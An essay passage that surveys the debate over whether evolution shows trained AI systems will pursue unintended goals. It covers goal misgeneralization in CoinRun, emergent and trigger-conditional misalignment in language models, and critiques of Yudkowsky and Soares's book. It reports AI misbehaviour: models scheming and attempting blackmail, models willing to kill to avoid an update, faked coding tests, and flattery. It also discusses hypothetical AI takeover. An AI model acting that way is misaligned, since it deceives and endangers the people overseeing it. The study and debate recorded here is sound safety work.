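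Pope sees no comparable reserve for AI to release. Developers spend most of their computing power on one large training run, not on millions of small networks that they then delete. They do usually train each new model from scratch, but it uses so much more computing power than the last one that reusing the earlier work would add little. For the human mechanism to produce a sharp left turn in AI, he wrote, a developer would have to do three things:

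1. Deliberately create an obvious inner learner whose own training objective does not mention human values.
2. Give that learner roughly billions of times more optimization power than the outer process that shapes it.
3. Let it run without any supervision, limits or intervention from the outer process.

He compared this to building cars with landmines for hubcaps. Such cars would explode, but other carmakers would learn nothing from them about the safety of their own.

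A later commenter on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* asked whether newer models that write very long chains of reasoning before answering come close to meeting these conditions. Another replied that they don't, because developers can train a model on the content of its reasoning, while natural selection can't pass an animal's experiences to its offspring through genes. The model also keeps what it has learned about human values when it starts a new chain. The same commenter expected developers to move towards reasoning that isn't in human language, which would make such training harder.

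### What the human jump is evidence for

Pope's post won first prize in an AI contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy in September 2023, and two critical replies appeared within ten days. In one of them, Mowshowitz imagined a history in which civilization developed gradually over millions of years and people consciously tried to maximize their fitness. He argued that anyone who learned this was the real history would surely worry less about a sharp left turn in AI, so our actual history must be some reason to worry more.

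Pope answered with probabilities. Let G be the hypothesis that some general feature of optimization causes sharp left turns, and let H be the human jump. Observing H multiplies the odds in favour of G by

P(H | G) / P(H | not G)

Soares's argument requires the jump to be very likely if G is true and very unlikely if it is false, which makes this ratio large. Pope thinks culture would have caused the jump whether or not G is true. Both probabilities are then close to 1, so the ratio is also close to 1 and the odds hardly change. If culture had only an even chance of causing the jump without G, the odds would double.

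Mowshowitz agreed that an inevitable jump is no evidence, and that people should then discuss its causes directly. But he thought most people find those causes far from obvious until they see the result. He also didn't see why a useful parallel needs a billionfold difference in optimization power or a deliberately built inner learner, since natural selection does nothing deliberately. Pope replied that he had listed the conditions for a repeat of the human mechanism, not for every way an AI could become misaligned.

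The disagreement therefore depends on how well people understand the human jump. The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit argued that they don't understand it well enough. Animals already had ways to pass things on without genes. Young animals imitate their parents, and beavers leave dams behind. In movement-related parts of a monkey's brain, about a tenth of the neurons respond both when the monkey acts and when it sees another do the same thing. Kulveit found it suspicious that only humans benefited so much from passing on knowledge, if it was so valuable and animals already had the means to do it.

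He also suggested that culture may have become a second evolutionary process. People copied ideas from one another, and successful ideas spread much faster than genes could. This process led to fire, symbolic language and trade. If so, the jump came from a new kind of search that arose by accident, and something similar might happen among AIs without warning. A commenter answered that the animal channels are far weaker than speech, and that animals don't keep improving on what earlier generations learned. Pope's account still seems to hold with that change of wording.

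Kulveit's objection weakens Pope's claim of "no evidence" more than it helps Soares. If nobody knows why humans jumped ahead, P(H | not G) should be well below 1, but nobody can say how far below. Kulveit was sceptical of drawing strong conclusions from human evolution in either direction, but he disputed Pope's claim that AI has no large reserve to release. In 2023, GPT-4 forgot anything new a person had explained to it once they opened a new conversation, while a human would have remembered.

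### Fast progress without the analogy

Pope did not rule out very fast progress. He thought AIs might speed it up by doing AI research or gathering their own training data, though he expected a smaller jump than the one human culture had produced. Mowshowitz answered that AIs as good at research as people, working faster and in many copies, could speed up development by orders of magnitude, which he would count as a sharp left turn.

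Pope replied that faster progress alone would not be a sharp left turn, because alignment would also have to fail. In his 2023 post, he had expected alignment mostly to hold. He listed eight alignment techniques and eleven recent capability advances, and expected none of the advances to ruin any of the techniques, even though the researchers behind the advances had not tried to keep them compatible. He was more worried about AIs that choose their own training data, because he thought data shapes values more than network design does. Mowshowitz replied that methods that work on today's models may still fail on much more capable ones, as Soares predicts.

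Byrnes returned to the dispute in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025). He compared the claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment with the opposite claim, and traced their conflict partly to different assumptions about how much AIs will act on their own and how much people will supervise them. He ended up mostly pessimistic, but suggested some approaches that might work.

He had already pressed Pope on this point in 2023, arguing that language models could not yet learn on their own as humans do, but that future ones probably would. Pope answered that such learning needs a reliable way to tell good work from bad. A model can make many attempts at a task, train on the ones a checker rates best, and repeat. This works well in chess, where the rules settle who won, and in mathematics, where a program can check a proof. Pope thought that most important fields have no checker that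 reliable, so models would eventually produce attempts that scored well but weren't good. Mowshowitz saw a danger in the same loop, because each new model would inherit the checker's mistakes and might amplify them.

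## What trained AI systems show about learned goals

Yudkowsky and Soares brought the evolution analogy to general readers in September 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to *IABIED Book Review*, the book's main claim is that humanity would almost certainly die out if anyone built superintelligent AI soon. In January 2026, a LessWrong user called peralice objected that people can now study trained AIs directly and so have little use for the analogy. Peralice compared using the analogy to estimating the deaths in a coming war from the average of all past wars. Someone who knows nothing else might start with that average, but almost any evidence about the particular war should outweigh it.

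On this view, the analogy may have been a reasonable guide in 2005. In 2015 it still seemed likely that any AI capable of intelligent behaviour would have goals that were easy to observe. Chatbots now hold intelligent conversations but show little sign of such goals.

Peralice accepted the weak form of the analogy, that something produced by selection can end up with goals that differ from the selection criterion. One commenter replied that evolution was only one piece of evidence for a more general argument, that a good training score doesn't show how a network achieves it and so doesn't show what it will do in other situations. Researchers can test that argument without mentioning evolution.

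### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) published the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The researchers used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts on the left and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training.

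The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end, regardless of the random seed used in training. They called this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. They drew the evolution analogy themselves, and added that stand-ins such as food often bring rewards more frequently than the real objective does.

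To say that an agent has the wrong goal, one has to infer a goal from behaviour. Langosco and colleagues wrote the inference as

η(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) η(R)

Here R is a possible goal, and τ is the path the agent took. η(R) is how plausible the goal was beforehand, and p(τ | R) is the probability that an agent with that goal would take that path. As long as the coin lies at the end of the level, "get the coin" and "reach the end" predict the same path, so watching the agent gives no evidence for one goal over the other. A level with the coin in the middle can provide that evidence. The researchers also required that the agent's path fit some goal better than it fit a device with no goal. They carried out the full calculation only in a small grid world.

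Even in CoinRun, the agent's goal was not obvious. The agent might have been heading for a tall wall that faces left, and it took further tests to show that "move right" was the better description. Counting how often an agent gets the coin could also mislead. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a similar agent, trained on 100,000 levels, got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference could come from better avoidance of monsters and lava rather than from seeking the coin.

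In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, excluding cases where the red line blocked its way, although nothing in the reward had favoured colour over shape. A third agent earned points for opening chests, which required keys, and trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless. This agent is perhaps the closest to people who eat sugar they don't need, since it kept gathering something that had been scarce and useful in training.

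The same experiments suggest that developers can sometimes correct a learned goal with a small change to the training data. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to fetch them from any part of it.

But developers have to know what to vary. In a maze where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, the agent learned to go to the corner, and it kept using location as a guide until the researchers had spread the cheese over quite a large area. *CoinRun* describes an agent that kept learning in levels where the coin had been moved, without any information about reward there. It turned back for the coin where the standard agent got stuck. This method still requires access to the new levels, and developers may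 not have access to the situations that worry Soares.

### Language models

Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, are much harder to interpret. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that models they had trained to write flawed code also declared themselves Nazis and behaved badly in other ways. They called this emergent misalignment. This training involved only code, so the result clearly shows that training in one context can change behaviour in others.

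The result can also encourage optimists. If bad behaviours are correlated, good ones may be too, and training a model to act well in one respect could improve it in many. On their book's website, in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call this a positive but minor update. They doubt that a superintelligence would produce good results by pursuing whatever the model represents as "goodness", which might, for instance, give too much weight to social consensus. They also doubt that having the concept means a model is driven by it, since light retraining can make the same model profess virtue or vice.

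Developers can limit the spread with inoculation prompting, which means telling a model to misbehave during training so that it behaves better once the instruction is gone. However, *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions against emergent misalignment can hide it, so that it appears only when the context contains certain triggers. A developer who tested such a model without the trigger might wrongly conclude that the problem had gone. This resembles testing the CoinRun agent only on levels with the coin at the end.

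A more favourable result comes from a test of whether a model acting as a stock trader would use inside information. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* quotes the finding that instructions strongly discouraging this reduced misbehaviour to nearly 0%, while instructions strongly encouraging it raised misbehaviour to nearly 100%. The essay argues that the model had been unsure what its users wanted and did the right thing once it knew. The result shows that a developer can control this behaviour with a sentence or two. It is weaker evidence that the model cares about honest trading, because the model cheated almost every time it was encouraged to, and a model that mainly follows instructions would behave the same way in both cases.

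Pope argues that AIs, unlike ancestral humans, will have a concept of the values their makers want them to have. *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, on the book's website, gives relevant evidence from chatbots that encouraged users' delusions. Asked in the abstract, ChatGPT readily says that this is harmful, yet it has done it in long conversations. Yudkowsky and Soares call this early evidence that an AI that knows what friendliness is won't necessarily act friendly. They allow that the model may temporarily lose access to what it knows six hours into a conversation. That would be a failure of ability rather than of goals, and the conversations alone don't show which kind of failure occurred.

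### Red barns and sucralose

In chapter 4 of their book, Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution to argue that the link between what an AI is trained for and what it ends up wanting is complicated and perhaps impossible to predict. Lawfare's review mentions their examples of ice cream and Doritos. They also use sucralose, a sweetener that satisfies the evolved taste for sugar but provides almost none of the energy that made the taste useful. Nobody could easily have foreseen it by looking at what selection favoured. Sucralose adds to Yudkowsky's older example of sugar because people had to invent something new before the taste could be separated so completely from its original use.

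On their website, *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was...* restates the argument without evolution. An AI that learns to paint a barn red may come to like smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks. All of these lead to a red barn in training, but they could lead to very different outcomes if the AI became much smarter.

The same page reports an online poll about the human side of the analogy. A "shady superbeing" offers, for $1, to give one of your chromosomes to each of a million children born next year. Of more than 1,500 respondents, 48.9% refused. When the price rose to $10,000, only 30% accepted. The website equates the offer with having 1,000,000 / 46 ≈ 21,739 children, but the right figure is about 43,500, because a child inherits only 23 chromosomes from each parent. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against taking the poll too seriously. The respondents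 were mostly Yudkowsky's Twitter followers, and some may have distrusted the superbeing or accepted for altruistic reasons. Still, people who strongly wanted to spread their genes would be very unlikely to refuse the offer at $1.

The philosopher Will MacAskill thought the analogy was fine for showing a layperson that training doesn't automatically produce the intended goal, but bad for showing how hard alignment is. Developers will try to make AIs that behave well in new environments, whereas no one was trying to make creatures that would maximize IGF in new environments. Developers can test an AI in many situations, including ones chosen to make it fail. They can shape a single mind in fine detail and partly look inside it. They can also train against a general desire to replicate or gain power, which natural selection rewarded heavily.

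Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, replied that MacAskill had attacked only part of a longer argument. As Gillen reads the book, evolution and some examples from AI support only the first premise, that the preferences produced by a single training run depend on the training environment in complicated ways. Yudkowsky and Soares add that some of these complications are hard to notice and some are hard to fix. Others may appear only after an AI has thought for a long time, revised its own goals or built new AIs. Their conclusion that alignment is unrealistically difficult with current understanding depends on all of these claims.

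A commenter objected that the book never carefully separates a single training run from the whole development process, in which people examine results and make changes. Gillen agreed, but thought this mattered little because general readers can work out for themselves that repeated adjustment won't be enough if watching an AI's behaviour reveals little about any odd goals and fixes for them often don't carry over to new situations.

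The experiments support Gillen's first premise well, but the evidence is mixed on whether developers can notice and fix faulty goals. In CoinRun, moving the coin immediately revealed the fault, and adding a little variety to training mostly fixed it, as MacAskill would hope. *Conditional misalignment* suggests that in language models a fix may only appear to work. Neither kind of experiment tests what happens when an AI reflects on its goals or builds a successor, and the book's conclusion relies heavily on those stages.

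Rob Bensinger of MIRI compared the difficulty to that of testing a general who might stage a coup. Giving the general one new soldier a day makes his power grow gradually, but tests done before he can succeed don't reliably show what he will do once he can. Another defender doubted that a developer could run the crucial test, since the AI would have to believe it had a real chance to take over. MacAskill calls the danger of a takeover enormously important but disputes that catastrophe is nearly certain, putting the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 1% to 10%.

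### Human drives or alien ones

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu made a more hostile case in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). They work at Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say it will help destroy the world. They argued, much as Pope did, that gradient descent is more like learning in a brain than like natural selection. They also complained that chapter 4 contains almost no research on real models.

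They found the book's main empirical case on its website, which lists six kinds of misbehaviour as signs of "alien drives":

- An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 schemed and attempted blackmail.
- In a hypothetical scenario, nine out of ten models were willing to kill a person to avoid an update, or at least acted as if they were.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on coding tasks by faking tests.
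- Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler".
- An update made ChatGPT extremely flattering.
- Chatbots drew some users into delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Barnett and colleagues answered that all of this is distinctly human, since Hitler was a real person and people also cheat and flatter. They added that such behaviour is rare. Yudkowsky and Soares support enhancing human intelligence, and Barnett and colleagues argued that models morally similar to people should be about as acceptable as people enhanced in this way.

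A LessWrong user called S.K., who sided with the book, offered stranger examples. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, developed a persona obsessed with spirals and got users to post messages about it on Reddit. Grok's behaviour also seemed less human to S.K. because it reportedly came from an instruction not to shy away from well-supported politically incorrect claims, and few people would respond to that by playing Hitler. The book's website adds a case in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly walled Minecraft players into a small box to protect them.

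S.K. also argued that it would be little comfort if an AI had human drives, because aligning it could still be as hard as preventing Germans from embracing Nazism. This seems the better reply. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so almost anything they do will resemble something people do. The resemblance doesn't show that developers got the goal they wanted. The CoinRun agent's habit of running to the right is easy to understand, but it was still the wrong goal. But a familiar wrong goal is easier to anticipate than an incomprehensible one, and the website's list is weak evidence that current models' goals are incomprehensible.

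Barnett and colleagues think that people usually get what they train for. For example, someone raised in a culture that condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. S.K. replied that people have kept having extramarital sex in societies that condemned it. Both examples are plausible, and together they suggest that training may shape what a learner approves of more reliably than what it does. That would also fit ChatGPT's behavior with deluded users.

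Barnett and colleagues called the theory unfalsifiable because of how Yudkowsky and Soares treat good behaviour. Millions of people use AIs every day in situations that never came up in training, and rarely catch one plotting against humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares reply on their book's website that an AI trained to sound friendly will sound friendly whatever its goals are. Barnett and colleagues compared this to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies plans to poison the office. Many goals are compatible with sharing cookies, they argued, but the suspicion is absurd without specific evidence.

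The comparison with the colleague leaves out that people share a biology and have long experience of what human generosity usually means. They have much less of either to go on with an AI. S.K. added that no current model could survive on its own or take over, so the lack of attempts is little evidence of what a more capable one would do. But this reply makes the book's forecast about superintelligence very hard to test before it is too late. One commenter doubted that Yudkowsky and Soares would change their minds even if none of the six kinds of misbehaviour had ever occurred. The two did count emergent misalignment as slightly good news, so they give some weight to evidence from current models, though they think it may not carry over to superintelligence.

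Part of their theory can be tested now. Chapter 4 suggests that an AI's preferences may be so chaotic that repeating the same training could produce different ones. If so, developers could learn little from earlier models. If learned goals instead depend on data and network design in regular ways, researchers could discover the rules in advance. The CoinRun results support the second view, because the agent learned the same wrong goal in repeated runs and improved as the training levels became more varied. Yet the researchers were somewhat surprised that their maze agent kept heading for the corner when the cheese appeared elsewhere. Developers can use such rules only after finding them, and small game-playing agents may follow simpler rules than large language models.

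In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk, takes a position between the two camps. He considers the worry about strange drives serious but finds it less alarming than Yudkowsky and Soares do, especially for AIs of intermediate ability. Training on human writing gives these AIs human-like concepts that could shape what they want. He thinks they matter most because people could use them to help make more powerful AIs safe.
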